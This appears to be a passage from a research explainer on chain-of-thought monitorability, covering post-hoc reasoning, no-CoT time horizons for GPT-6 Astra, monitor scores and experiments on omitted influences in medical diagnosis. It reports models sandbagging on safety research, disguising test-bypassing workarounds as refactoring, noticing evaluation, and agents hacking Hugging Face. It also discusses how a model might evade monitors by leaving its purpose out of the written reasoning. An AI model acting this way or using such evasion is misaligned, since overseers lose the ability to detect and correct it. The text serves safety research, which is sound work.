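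These cases show that a model can write reasons for a choice that the researchers caused, but not how often this happens without intervention. Another result suggests that the reasoning helped determine the choice. With thinking off, the same push induced 29% of tool calls in Qwen3-4B on When2Call, down from 62%, and prevented 18%, down from 49%. If the reasoning only justified a choice already made, removing it should have made little difference. However, the push acted on every token, so its larger effect with thinking on could also come from the longer responses receiving more of it.

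*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) found a similar pattern in five models without special reasoning training. The models answered two-option questions, such as whether a sentence about sports was plausible. On most tasks, a probe could accurately predict a model's answer before the reasoning started. The probe did worst on logical deduction, where writing out steps generally improved the models' accuracy most. When Cox and colleagues pushed one model towards calling an implausible sentence plausible, it wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

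They had little success changing a reasoning model's answers this way. They still expect reasoning models to work backwards from early answers, because it saves effort. If a model is confident and usually right, working everything out again gains little, and a mistake in the new working could lead to a wrong answer. But when the first answer is wrong, working backwards would produce false support for it.

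### Whether an early answer is a decision

All this evidence depends on the inference that a model has settled on an answer if the answer is readable. One of Boppana and colleagues' examples shows how that inference can fail. R1 was asked what a print statement outputs in Python 3. As it went through the options, the probe's confidence in B rose to 90%. At step 38, R1 identified B as following Python 2 syntax and changed its answer. Stopping the reasoning at 90% confidence would have kept the mistake.

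A probe may also detect a word that the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, used puzzles in which models discuss several candidates by name. They examined Qwen3.5-4B just before it first named a wrong candidate, in responses where it had not yet named the right one. One probe identified the upcoming name 96.6% of the time. Another, trained on the same activations to identify the final answer, was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% by chance. If the upcoming name had also been the final answer, a researcher could have mistaken the first probe's success for evidence that the model had decided on its answer.

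This problem probably doesn't explain the results on MMLU. Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on that benchmark with a probe like the one in *Reasoning Theater*. They could read the final answer more easily than the next option the model mentioned, and often before it had mentioned any option. On questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5%, so it was picking up something about this model's answer and not just the question's content. The team still cautions that a readable answer doesn't show when a model commits to it.

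Forced answering can also mislead by making a model seem to have lost an answer it still has. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) tested versions of Olmo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model, on sums with four- and six-digit numbers. The models often gave the correct total before any reasoning, did much worse partway through, and recovered near the end. They may have still had the answer partway through but given a partial result because the text broke off in the middle of a column.

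In every condition, at most 18.8% of runs had a correct answer halfway through the reasoning and kept it at every later point. A researcher who compared only the first and last answers would conclude that many of these sums were settled from the start, but looking for the last change in the answer would put the decision near the end.

On other tasks, the answer is rarely available early. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports an experiment in which fewer than 4% of the answers that ended up correct were already correct after the first step. Accuracy rose gradually as the model worked through the remaining steps.

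An early answer can also be easy to overturn. When Cox and colleagues replaced models' reasoning with dots on a task about spotting anachronisms, the models mostly gave the same answer. But when the team instead substituted reasoning that contained a mistake, every model changed its answer more than half the time.

Later steps can therefore be real checks on a first guess. In Chu and colleagues' maths experiments, further reasoning corrected wrong answers far more often than it made right ones wrong. But text that looks like checking may also be a justification for a mistake, as in Ding and colleagues' spatial puzzles. Of the shortest quarter of responses to those puzzles, 58% contained invented observations, compared with 85% of the longest quarter.

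### Unneeded reasoning as evidence

When a model reasons more than it needs to, its text is a poor guide to when it decided and how sure it was. Someone who read R1's reasoning about the "New World Order" would think all four options were still open. They would also misjudge how much comparing the options contributed, since the probe predicted the same answer before R1 compared them.

The reasons a model states may still be true if it settled on its answer before it finished writing them. Lanham and colleagues point out that reasoning written after the answer is settled can be faithful, and that reasoning which came first can be unfaithful. A person who sees at once that 51 is divisible by 3 may explain that its digits add up to 6, and that may be how they knew. But if a model needed its steps, they had to be good enough to lead it to the answer, even if they left out something else that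 influenced it. If it didn't need them, it could have reached the same answer with wrong or incomplete steps.

Boppana and colleagues relate this to the philosopher Paul Grice's account of cooperative conversation, in which speakers are relevant, truthful, clear and concise. Training for correct answers tends to reward relevance and truth, because false or irrelevant steps lead to mistakes, but it does little to reward clarity or brevity. This would explain why reasoning usually stays on topic and isn't blatantly false, but can continue for pages without revealing an answer that the activations already contain.

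A monitor that reads all the reasoning before it allows an action can still catch a stated intention to cheat, however late it appears. It is more likely to miss cheating when the reasoning gives an innocent explanation for a choice that had a different cause, as Qwen3-4B's did after the push.

Comparing a model's answers with and without written reasoning can help people decide how to read that reasoning. If the answers match, it is safer to read the reasoning as an explanation of the answer than as a record of how the model decided. One match could be chance, but if the model chooses the same tool with and without the reasoning over many runs, the choice almost certainly didn't depend on it.

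## How much GPT-6 Astra and earlier models can do without written steps

Running a model with and without written reasoning can show whether a particular choice depended on it. Safety researchers also want to know how hard a task can be before a model needs written reasoning, since the model could do easier tasks without leaving a record. They measure this with the no-CoT time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes without written reasoning at a 50% success rate.

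### How *Think Fast* measures the horizon

*Think Fast*, a paper from June 2026, estimated this horizon using data from 2019 to April 2026. Its main tests are 31 public benchmarks with short answers, including arithmetic, school exams, competition maths, chess puzzles, sudoku and detecting sabotage. The model has to answer these in a single token, which leaves no room for reasoning in the reply. Six more benchmarks ask for longer output, such as a computer program, so a model could do some of its working in the answer.

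Each task comes with an estimate of how long it takes a person. The team fitted a curve to the model's success rates, with the form

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k},$$

where $p(t)$ is the predicted success rate on tasks that take a person time $t$, after a correction for lucky guesses, and $k$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the success rate is one half, so $h$ is the time horizon. Every benchmark counts equally, however many questions it has.

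Success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer, with no sudden drop at the horizon. For example, if $h$ is 3 minutes and $k$ is 0.55, the curve predicts success on about 65% of one-minute tasks and 34% of ten-minute tasks.

For GPT-5.5, the horizon was 3.0 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. Across models, it had doubled about once a year. At that rate, it would reach 7 minutes in about 15 months and 30 minutes in a little over three years. The team made similar forecasts. Its median prediction was that horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and it expected 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

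### Astra's results

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the team behind *Think Fast* ran its tests on it within days. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* describes the results. The prompt told Astra to make the final answer the first token of its reply, and Astra used no hidden reasoning tokens. The table compares its accuracy with GPT-5.5's on some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 (%) | GPT-6 Astra (%) |
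|---|---|---|
| Chains of lookups | 63 | 100 |
| Causal reasoning | 44 | 100 |
| False beliefs (Sally-Anne) | 59 | 99 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) | 28 | 92 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder grid puzzles) | 1 | 55 |
| Competition maths | 39 | 77 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 64 | 89 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| KenKen (number-grid puzzles) | 3 | 15 |

Many of the largest gains are on tasks that need serial reasoning. In a chain of lookups, each result is the key to the next lookup, and Astra followed chains of ten without an error. This is consistent with the theory that a fixed number of layers limits serial work, because ten dependent steps can fit within the layers of a large model. Astra may therefore need no written steps for a task that people would solve in ten.

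Astra did so well that its horizon is hard to estimate. It scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks, compared with four for GPT-5.5, and the 50% point on a fitted curve is unreliable without enough failures on longer tasks. Fitting a curve to the 31 short-answer benchmarks as they stand gives a horizon of 2.5 hours, with an interval from 13 minutes to far beyond the longest tasks in the suite.

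The team therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that would take a person between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. The estimate fell to 18.7 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. Leaving out the benchmarks on which Astra's performance didn't vary gave 9.2 minutes, which is probably too low because it discards the tasks Astra does best. The team thinks the true figure is probably between 15 and 40 minutes.

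A reader objected that the curve fitted to the real data doesn't predict those zeros. The reply was that the curve isn't very informative when a model gets nearly everything right, and that Astra still fails many short puzzles. It would indeed be surprising if a model that solves 15% of KenKen grids could do a 96-hour task in one pass. But the number of imaginary benchmarks is arbitrary and affects the estimate. With three, at 4, 8 and 16 hours, the median estimate is 43 minutes. Across all the variations the team tried, the median ranged from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours.

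The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the horizon separately, using only competition maths. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains the first result. AISI gave a higher figure in December, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

| Test | Astra's horizon | Earlier models |
|---|---|---|
| *Think Fast* benchmarks as they stand | 2.5 hours | 3.0 minutes (GPT-5.5) |
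| With ten imaginary benchmarks | 18.7 minutes | – |
| Without benchmarks that showed no variation | 9.2 minutes | – |
| AISI, competition maths, September | 30.9 minutes | 3.6 minutes (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| AISI, mathematics, December | about 40 minutes | at most about 6 minutes |

The AISI figures fit the *Think Fast* result for competition maths, where Astra's horizon was about 24 minutes, with an interval from 17 to 41. They are less informative about other kinds of work, since Astra's horizon in the same suite was 15 seconds on KenKen and 1.7 hours on decoding hidden messages. A horizon of 40 minutes therefore means that people need about 40 minutes for the maths problems Astra gets right half the time, not that Astra can do 40 minutes' worth of any kind of thinking.

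Succeeding half the time is also a low standard of reliability. On the curve that gives a 50% horizon of 18.7 minutes, Astra succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person about a minute and a half or less.

AISI warned in September that its estimate might be inflated because Astra could have seen some of the problems in training and recalled the answers without reasoning. A side experiment in *Think Fast* makes it unlikely that memory explains the whole result. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the end of each question raised Astra's score on competition maths by 12 points. The numbers contain no reasoning, but they give the model more positions at which to compute in parallel before it answers. This should help a model that is working out an answer more than one that is recalling it.

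Even with these doubts, Astra is well ahead of the forecasts. A model on the earlier trend would have had a horizon of about 4 minutes in September 2026. The team's interval for Astra starts at 8 minutes, which exceeds the level the team had predicted for 2028, and includes the 30 minutes it had expected by the end of the decade. The interval for GPT-5.5 is very wide, so it is uncertain exactly how much Astra improved on it, but not whether it improved. On the same benchmarks, Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 in 33 of 37 cases and scored 19.5 points higher on average across all 37.

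### Recurrent depth and other explanations

A change in the model's design may partly explain this. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), the technology publication The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth. A transformer with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, runs some of its layers again on their own output before producing a token, instead of using each layer once.

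Suppose a model has 60 layers and runs 20 of them three times. Each token then gets 100 layers of serial computation instead of 60. The extra 40 do some of the work that would otherwise need written steps, without producing any text. A model that could repeat layers without limit might do nearly all its reasoning this way.

Astra doesn't go nearly that far. In response to the reports, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the depth of computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a commentary on the release, quotes his reply. His figure rules out long private loops, but it doesn't show how much deeper Astra is than its immediate predecessor. If both are within a factor of two of GPT-4, one could be up to four times as deep as the other.

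OpenAI attributes the change mainly to greater general ability. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI researcher and lead author of the 2025 paper on monitorability, wrote that the loss came from a jump in intelligence, not from the architecture. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* disputes this, arguing that Astra's general ability would predict a horizon of only 5 to 9 minutes, so something else must explain the rest of the rise to 30. The 5-to-9-minute figure is the commentator's own estimate, but the *Think Fast* forecasts also suggest a jump well above the trend.

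In November, OpenAI published a study of how different stages of a model's development affect monitoring. It used two indirect measures: the ability to reason without written steps and the ability to control what the written reasoning contains. The first improves with some changes of architecture and with better text prediction (lower perplexity) in the base model, before any later training. The second could increase with reinforcement learning and with training on text written by other models. The study therefore gives general support to both explanations of Astra's horizon but does not show how much each contributed.

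draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, reports a strong correlation between the perplexity of base models and what the finished models can do without written reasoning. A correlation of this kind can't fully separate better prediction from other things that tend to improve with it, such as a model's size. Still, it gives researchers outside the companies a way to anticipate the next rise, and draganover asks all leading developers to publish both figures.

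What developers can do about this depends on the cause. They can decide not to add more loops, but they are unlikely to stop trying to make models better at predicting text. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* therefore treats OpenAI's own explanation, better text prediction, as the worse of the two possibilities.

### What monitors could learn from Astra's reasoning

A long horizon shows what Astra can do when it has to answer at once. OpenAI used tests from its earlier paper *Monitoring Monitorability* to find out how much a monitor can learn when Astra is free to write out its steps. In these tests, Astra does a task, and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a hint changed Astra's answer, which theorem it used, or whether it cheated on a coding problem.

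The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases. One that catches 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

OpenAI compared how well a monitor did on Astra and on GPT-5.6 Sol under three conditions. When the monitor had only the written reasoning, it did worse on Astra at most reasoning lengths, though the gap narrowed as the reasoning got longer. It also generally did worse on Astra when it had the reasoning, actions and outputs together. It did better on Astra only when it had the actions and outputs without the reasoning.

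Part of the improvement on actions is real. In its final answers to some health questions, Astra more often acknowledged the information that had influenced them. But in another test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and the monitor caught Astra more often because it hid them less effectively.

Most of the loss in the reasoning came from Astra writing less. Its reasoning was shorter than Sol's, and it more often wrote little or none. At medium effort, Astra's reasoning was much shorter and it scored lower on almost every test. When OpenAI compared reasoning of equal length, several of the gaps largely closed.

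Comparing texts of equal length shows whether Astra's is as informative per token as Sol's. But a monitor can read only what Astra writes at the effort setting the developer chose, so comparing the models at equal effort is closer to actual use.

Some losses remained even when the reasoning was long, including in a test of destructive actions. In one health test, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons Astra gave appeared independent of that opinion. On coding tasks that can't be solved honestly, Astra did worse mainly when its reasoning was short. Sol tended to state openly that it was bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described the same kind of workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code. OpenAI doesn't consider this wording clear evidence of deliberate concealment, and attributes most of the gap to where the monitor drew the line between cheating and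 honest work.

AISI also found Astra's reasoning more compressed than that of earlier OpenAI models. Readers could generally follow it, but it contained more phrases with no clear meaning. AISI had some early evidence that the reasoning became harder to read in the later turns of a long task. AISI tested reasoning on single questions and didn't finish testing Astra as an agent, so its September results don't measure how often a monitor would miss something in practice.

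OpenAI concludes that Astra has less need and less inclination to put its reasoning into words. This weakens the two reasons, necessity and propensity, that Korbak and colleagues gave for why monitoring might work.

### Being able to skip steps and skipping them

The time horizon tests measure only the first of these. They force the model to answer immediately, and OpenAI has no plans to offer a mode in which Astra doesn't reason. Astra may still write nothing on a given task, as it sometimes did in the monitorability tests. An empty record could mean that Astra worked something out in its activations, or that the step was routine and needed little reasoning.

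A long horizon therefore sets a rough limit on what a model could do without a written record, not how often it does so. A model that can solve a 30-minute problem silently may still write out its reasoning on most such problems, out of habit or because this makes it more reliable. A model with a short horizon can also skip reasoning on a decision that matters, because many of these decisions, like choosing to do less than its best on a task, don't take long calculation.

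In November 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra had underperformed on safety research, and that its written reasoning usually showed no obvious decision to do so. Astra may have made that decision without writing it down. Or it may have made no decision, and its training may have left it with a tendency to put less effort into this kind of work. The lack of a written decision is consistent with both explanations, and Astra's long horizon shows only that the first is possible.

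Actions alone don't settle such cases either. OpenAI had noted in September that a monitor shown only poor work can't easily tell whether a model is holding back or lacks the ability. Written reasoning was supposed to help with this problem. Researchers can still compare the model's results on safety research with its results on equally difficult work in other fields, which could reveal underperformance but not the reason for it.

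Another difficulty is that models often consider who might be watching, according to AISI's December findings. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it, according to 凤凰网. Reasoning collected in tests may therefore be a poor sample of what a model writes, or leaves out, in ordinary use. Separate tests show that recent models are better at evading a monitor when told to, but these tests don't measure how models usually behave.

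AISI still considers monitoring useful where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes monitors as a core way to stop an agent before it does harm, since developers can't yet guarantee that their systems behave as intended. But AISI sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

### The dispute over oversight

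Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, as writing that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition maths "entirely in its head", which he called extremely concerning. Pachocki responded to the wider alarm by saying that confused reporting could start "a race into unmonitorability", in which other companies would give up readable reasoning because they thought OpenAI already had. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) points out that Greenblatt and Pachocki had written about this problem together. Both co-wrote the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which asked developers to measure monitorability and report the results.

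They disagree less about the direction of change than the exchange suggests. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published days later, Pachocki (2026) writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on written reasoning is "progressively diminishing", and gives three causes. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and at answering without any.

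The first cause matters because OpenAI has tried not to reward or penalise the reasoning itself. If a message to another agent is also part of how the model thinks, supervising the message also puts some pressure on the thinking.

Greenblatt worried mainly about future models. Greenblatt had helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and the investigators relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning. If later models did most of their reasoning in activations, a similar investigation would have much less evidence to work with. Buck Shlegeris, also at Redwood, warned that OpenAI could greatly increase looping once it had adopted the technique. Pachocki's figure for Astra's depth answers the concern about the present model, but it is not a commitment about future ones. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project welcomed the figure but still urged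 companies to go no further in this direction.

How dangerous the present model is depends partly on whether a harmful plan needs one long stretch of reasoning or can be built from many short ones. One reader of the *Think Fast* results argued that even four minutes of human-level planning is enough for a model to consider escaping and think of harmless-looking ways to explore the possibility, and that it could do this repeatedly during a long task. Another replied that 15 to 60 minutes isn't enough to plan an ambitious project or get past good monitors, if companies are reasonably competent and the measured figures are genuine.

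Both arguments treat the horizon as planning time, which goes beyond what the tests measured. The point about repetition is the stronger part of the first argument, because a model's actions and their results stay in its context and can carry a plan from one step to the next. But those actions are visible, so a monitor that follows the whole sequence might detect the plan as it develops.

OpenAI says that Astra doesn't seem able to hide reasoning that a task requires inside unrelated text, so the danger may be largely limited to misbehaviour that needs no written reasoning. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* objects that a model could write out the innocent parts of a calculation and leave out its purpose. It compares this to someone plotting a revolution who knows that the secret police will read their notebook, but can still use it for train schedules and the price of eggs. If so, the no-CoT horizon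 understates what a model could do without revealing why, because the model only has to keep the incriminating part out of the text.

OpenAI released Astra despite the decline because it relies mainly on the model being better behaved. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 serious cases for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* objects that OpenAI also used Astra's written reasoning as evidence of good behaviour, which weakens as that reasoning becomes less informative. The objection applies less to the counts of harmful actions, which don't depend on the reasoning revealing anything. It matters more for judging why Astra behaved well, since its reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol.

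Pachocki hopes to recover some of the loss by learning how different training goals affect the reasoning, and by combining it with monitors that read activations directly. OpenAI has also said it won't accept a further decline beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that its models are aligned, but the system card doesn't specify the limit.

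## A diagnosis task where necessary reasoning leaves out what mattered

Models can now do more without written steps, but hard enough tasks still require them. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) argues for the hopeful view that a monitor can rely on the reasoning in those tasks because the model had to use it. An October 2026 experiment on medical diagnosis shows that this view needs an important qualification.

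### Hints that models don't mention

Much of the evidence against trusting written reasoning comes from experiments with hints, which go back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023). Researchers ask a model the same question with and without a hint that favours one answer, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably 1020. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues found that hints could change answers without appearing in the reasoning.

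That work predates reasoning models, but they have the same problem. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested reasoning models with downloadable weights. In 11.8% of the cases where a hint influenced the answer, neither the reasoning nor the reply acknowledged the hint.

Emmons and colleagues explain such omissions by noting that written reasoning can be either a post-hoc rationalisation, as performative reasoning on easy questions may be, or the computation that produces the answer. They argue that the known failures came from tasks where the model didn't need written reasoning, so it could use the hint without mentioning it. When a model has to reason in writing, a monitor should be able to see what went into the answer.

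Their own experiments supported this. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Stickland, 2026) summarises the central result: when a model needed several steps of arithmetic to act on an outside influence, its reasoning no longer left that influence out.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, consider the distinction valuable but too coarse. A model may need written reasoning to reach its answer but not to take a particular fact into account. Suppose a model diagnoses patients from their symptoms, blood tests and age. It may need written steps to convert the blood results into familiar units, but may then be able to allow for the patient's age in a single forward pass. A monitor looking for the effect of age might find nothing, even though the model needed the written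 reasoning to make the diagnosis.

### Four levels of necessity

Bürger and colleagues therefore ask what the reasoning is necessary for. Their four levels depend on both the task and the property the monitor is meant to detect. The examples in the table, adapted from theirs, concern a monitor that checks whether a model cheats on a coding task.

| Level | What needs the written reasoning | Example |
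|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The task is simple, and so is the cheat: the model writes the expected test results straight into its program. |
| 1 | The answer | The model has to reason to discover that it can't solve the task, but then decides at once to write in the expected results. |
| 2 | The answer and the monitored property | The option of cheating affects the model's reasoning about the task at several points, but no step is mainly about cheating. |
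| 3.m | At least *m* forward passes in a row, devoted mainly to the property | The cheat is so complicated that the model needs *m* consecutive passes to plan it. |

Anything that meets one level's conditions also meets those of the levels below it. Level 1 rules out an answer the model had ready before it wrote anything, but the model may still have settled on its answer early in the text and spent the rest justifying it.

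Even Level 3 doesn't guarantee that the text will reveal anything, because a model could write unrelated words while it computes. Still, Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work at that level if *m* is large enough. They think Emmons and colleagues very likely tested Level 3, which would explain why the earlier experiments found almost no failures.

### Estimating how often a fact mattered

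Bürger and colleagues remove a fact from the prompt and run the model many times to estimate the minimum number of answers that the fact influenced. They use an estimate because nobody can yet look inside a model and count those answers directly.

Let $p_{xt}$ be the probability that the model gives the correct diagnosis. The first subscript is 1 if the prompt contains the fact and 0 if it doesn't. The second is 1 if the model reasons in writing and 0 if it answers directly. Among correct answers reached with the fact and with reasoning, the share that the fact must have influenced is at least

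$$R = \frac{\max(0,\; p_{11} - p_{01})}{p_{11}}.$$

Suppose the model reasons in writing and gives the correct diagnosis 60% of the time when the prompt includes the fact and 45% of the time when it doesn't. In 100 attempts with the fact, 60 are correct. If the model could have reached at most 45 of those without the fact's influence, the fact must have influenced at least 15. That gives $R$ = 0.15/0.60 = 0.25, or 25% of the correct answers.

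Now let $\pi$ be the share of those correct answers whose reasoning uses the fact. The monitorability score compares how often the reasoning reveals the influence with how often the influence must have been there:

$$M = \min\left(1,\; \frac{\pi}{R}\right).$$

If 2% of the reasoning uses the fact, the score is 0.02/0.25 = 0.08. A score below 1 means the reasoning revealed the influence less often than it occurred, even by the minimum estimate.

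The team calculates this score twice. The Level 0 version, $M_0$, includes cases where the model may not have needed to reason. The Level 1 version, $M_1$, uses only cases where $p_{10}$ is below 0.01, meaning the model would almost never have given the correct diagnosis directly. If post-hoc rationalisation were the only cause of failures, $M_0$ could be low but $M_1$ should be 1.

The true share of influenced answers can be much higher than $R$. Suppose a model uses a blood test in every diagnosis and is always right. If it could still reach the right diagnosis from other evidence in half the cases when the test is missing, $R$ is 0.5, even though the test influenced every answer.

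### Results from patients and athletes

Bürger and colleagues needed tasks that a model can do much better with reasoning and is unlikely to get right by luck. In one, the model chooses among 10 thyroid conditions using 22 facts from a real patient's record. In another, it chooses among 48 possible diagnoses for a synthetic patient, and in a third, it identifies which of 14 Olympic sports an athlete competed in. For comparison, the team included ordinary exam questions with hints.

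The researchers tested two Qwen3 models and two Gemma 4 models, the largest with 31 billion parameters, and give the most detail on Qwen3-8B. They removed a fact by deleting the sentence that contained it. They measured the direct answer by starting the model's reply with "The final answer is:" and reading the probability of each option.

Reasoning models often begin by restating all the information about the patient, so a second model labelled each fact in each piece of reasoning as absent, merely mentioned, or used to reach a conclusion. Only the last label counted. Its labels matched the team's on 93–95% of a sample. For every failure they found, the team checked ten more pieces of reasoning by hand, and their labels matched the second model's each time. The team counted borderline cases as used, which makes failures harder to find.

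On the thyroid task, the reasoning almost never used the patient's sex or whether there was a query about the patient's use of thyroxine, a thyroid hormone that doctors prescribe as a drug. Yet sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that needed reasoning, and the thyroxine query influenced at least 24%. Both $M_0$ and $M_1$ were close to zero, so the failures remained when the team looked only at necessary reasoning. On the synthetic patients, the reasoning also left out the influence of age and sex far too often. There were weaker signs of failure for two other facts, one of them on the Olympic task, but chance could explain those.

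The 19% and 24% are averages over only the cases where including the fact raised the chance of a correct diagnosis by more than 8 percentage points and the model needed its reasoning. For one of the ten conditions, compensated hypothyroidism, 13 of about 50 patients met both requirements for sex, and 14 did for the thyroxine query. The result shows that necessary reasoning can leave out an influence almost every time, but it doesn't show that this usually happens.

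On the exam questions with hints, Qwen3-8B could give the hinted answers without reasoning, consistent with Emmons and colleagues' explanation. Surprisingly, the smaller Qwen model and the smaller Gemma model gave some of the hinted answers only after reasoning, and that reasoning still mentioned the hint too rarely. Post-hoc rationalisation may therefore not explain every omission, even in the kind of experiment that inspired the idea.

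### How the influence gets in

These failures would be less troubling if the model wrote out all its reasoning and adjusted the answer for the patient's sex only at the end. A monitor would then at least have a reliable account of everything before the adjustment. Bürger and colleagues tested whether this happens, using the patients with compensated hypothyroidism.

The researchers started with reasoning that Qwen3-8B had written without knowing the patient's sex. They forced the model to answer at 20 points along the text and found the earliest point after which its preferred answer no longer changed. They then put the patient's sex back into the prompt but froze the reasoning text and the internal state the model had built up while writing it, so the model had only a single forward pass to take the sex into account.

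For the patient's sex, this changed the answer about 7% as much as having the fact from the start, and for the thyroxine query, about 14% as much. For a fact that normally raises the chance of a correct diagnosis by 15 points, that would be a rise of one or two points. If the model could add the influence at the end, the two changes should have been about the same size. Most of the influence must therefore have worked through the reasoning, which puts these failures at Level 2.

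The test is limited because, once an answer has stopped changing, the text may have fixed it so firmly that a single pass can do little to change it. If the answer is forced earlier, the model hasn't yet done the reasoning it needs to reach a diagnosis. The result also comes from one model and about a dozen patients per fact.

The experiment doesn't show what happened inside the model. Bürger and colleagues offer three possibilities. The fact may have nudged many steps in one direction. The model may have used it implicitly, for example by judging a blood result against the normal range for men. Or the model may have reasoned about the fact internally without writing that reasoning down.

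Implicit use is fairly innocent, since a doctor reading a man's blood test might not mention his sex either. But a monitor would miss a less innocent influence in the same way. If a model's belief that it is in training affects how it judges a harmful request, it could reason step by step about the request without ever mentioning training. The experiments used harmless facts as stand-ins for such influences, and nobody has measured which level of necessity dangerous behaviour usually reaches.

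Duzan and Stickland provide some evidence about influences that themselves require reasoning. They asked seven models to make everyday choices, such as which flight to book, and added information that counted against the option the model would otherwise have chosen. In the simple version, the prompt mentioned in passing that one airline's parent company had broken wage laws. In the harder version, the model had to connect facts scattered through the prompt: one company operates the airline, another handles its baggage and passengers on the ground, and that second company was fined for withholding overtime pay.

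When the remark changed the model's choice, a monitor detected its influence 12% of the time in the simple version and 51% in the harder one. The need for reasoning made the influence much easier to detect, but the monitor still missed about half the cases in the harder version, even though it knew which remark to look for. Some of the misses may be choices that changed by chance, although the team had first checked that the models' choices were stable without the remark.

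Stronger models could also handle longer chains without writing the connections out. Most models had to write them out when the chain reached six links, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 didn't have to until it reached 15.

### Why a single trace can't be judged

In one of Bürger and colleagues' examples, a 61-year-old man has a high level of TSH, the hormone that stimulates the thyroid, and a thyroxine level of 114. Qwen3-8B reasoned that 114 was normal and correctly diagnosed compensated hypothyroidism, in which the thyroid still makes enough thyroxine. It restated the patient's age and sex at the start of its reasoning but didn't mention them again. When the researchers removed his sex from the prompt, the model described the same thyroxine level as "a bit low" and diagnosed primary hypothyroidism instead.

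The man's sex may not have changed how the model read the blood test. When the team removed his age instead, the model also called the level a bit low and gave the same wrong diagnosis. Both runs may have gone differently by chance.

Suppose a fact makes no difference, and the model is right 60% of the time with or without it. If we run the model in pairs, once with the fact and once without, it will be right with the fact and wrong without it in 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of pairs. It would be a mistake to treat any of those pairs as proof that the fact influenced the answer.

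Making the model always pick its most probable token doesn't solve the problem. Deleting a sentence slightly changes the probabilities throughout the text, and one different word near the start can lead to quite different reasoning. Bürger and colleagues therefore draw conclusions only about a model's reasoning across many runs.

Some researchers do label individual answers. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, count a model as having relied on a hint if adding the hint switches its most probable answer to the hinted one. This gives them a label for every example, which they need to train and test monitors. The shortcut is more reasonable in their experiment because they trained the models to exploit hints. One model's accuracy on maths problems rose from about 60% to 99% with the hint, so few of the switches are likely to be due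 to chance. With an effect of 15 points, the labels would be much less reliable.

A person reading one diagnosis therefore can't conclude from these results that the patient's sex affected it, or assume that it didn't because the reasoning doesn't mention sex.

### What the score takes for granted

The score depends on a judgment about what reasoning should mention. No readable text could list everything that influenced a model, so Bürger and colleagues require it to include only the key factors. They assume that any fact with a large enough overall effect was a key factor in the answers it influenced. But they acknowledge that a fact could have a sizeable effect by repeatedly tipping close decisions. People could disagree about whether a good explanation has to include such a fact. Ignoring effects of 8 points or less reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

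The method also treats deleting a sentence as removing a fact. A prompt that doesn't give the patient's sex is unusual, which alone might make the model less accurate. The effect of the thyroxine query sentence may also come partly from its wording, because it adds little medical information. In the sample prompts, it says only that the patient has no such query, right after another sentence has said that the patient isn't taking thyroxine. The team required an effect to appear in more than five patients with the same condition, which rules out quirks of a single prompt but not a wording effect common to all of them. A useful check would be to change "male" to "female" where the correct diagnosis would stay the same.

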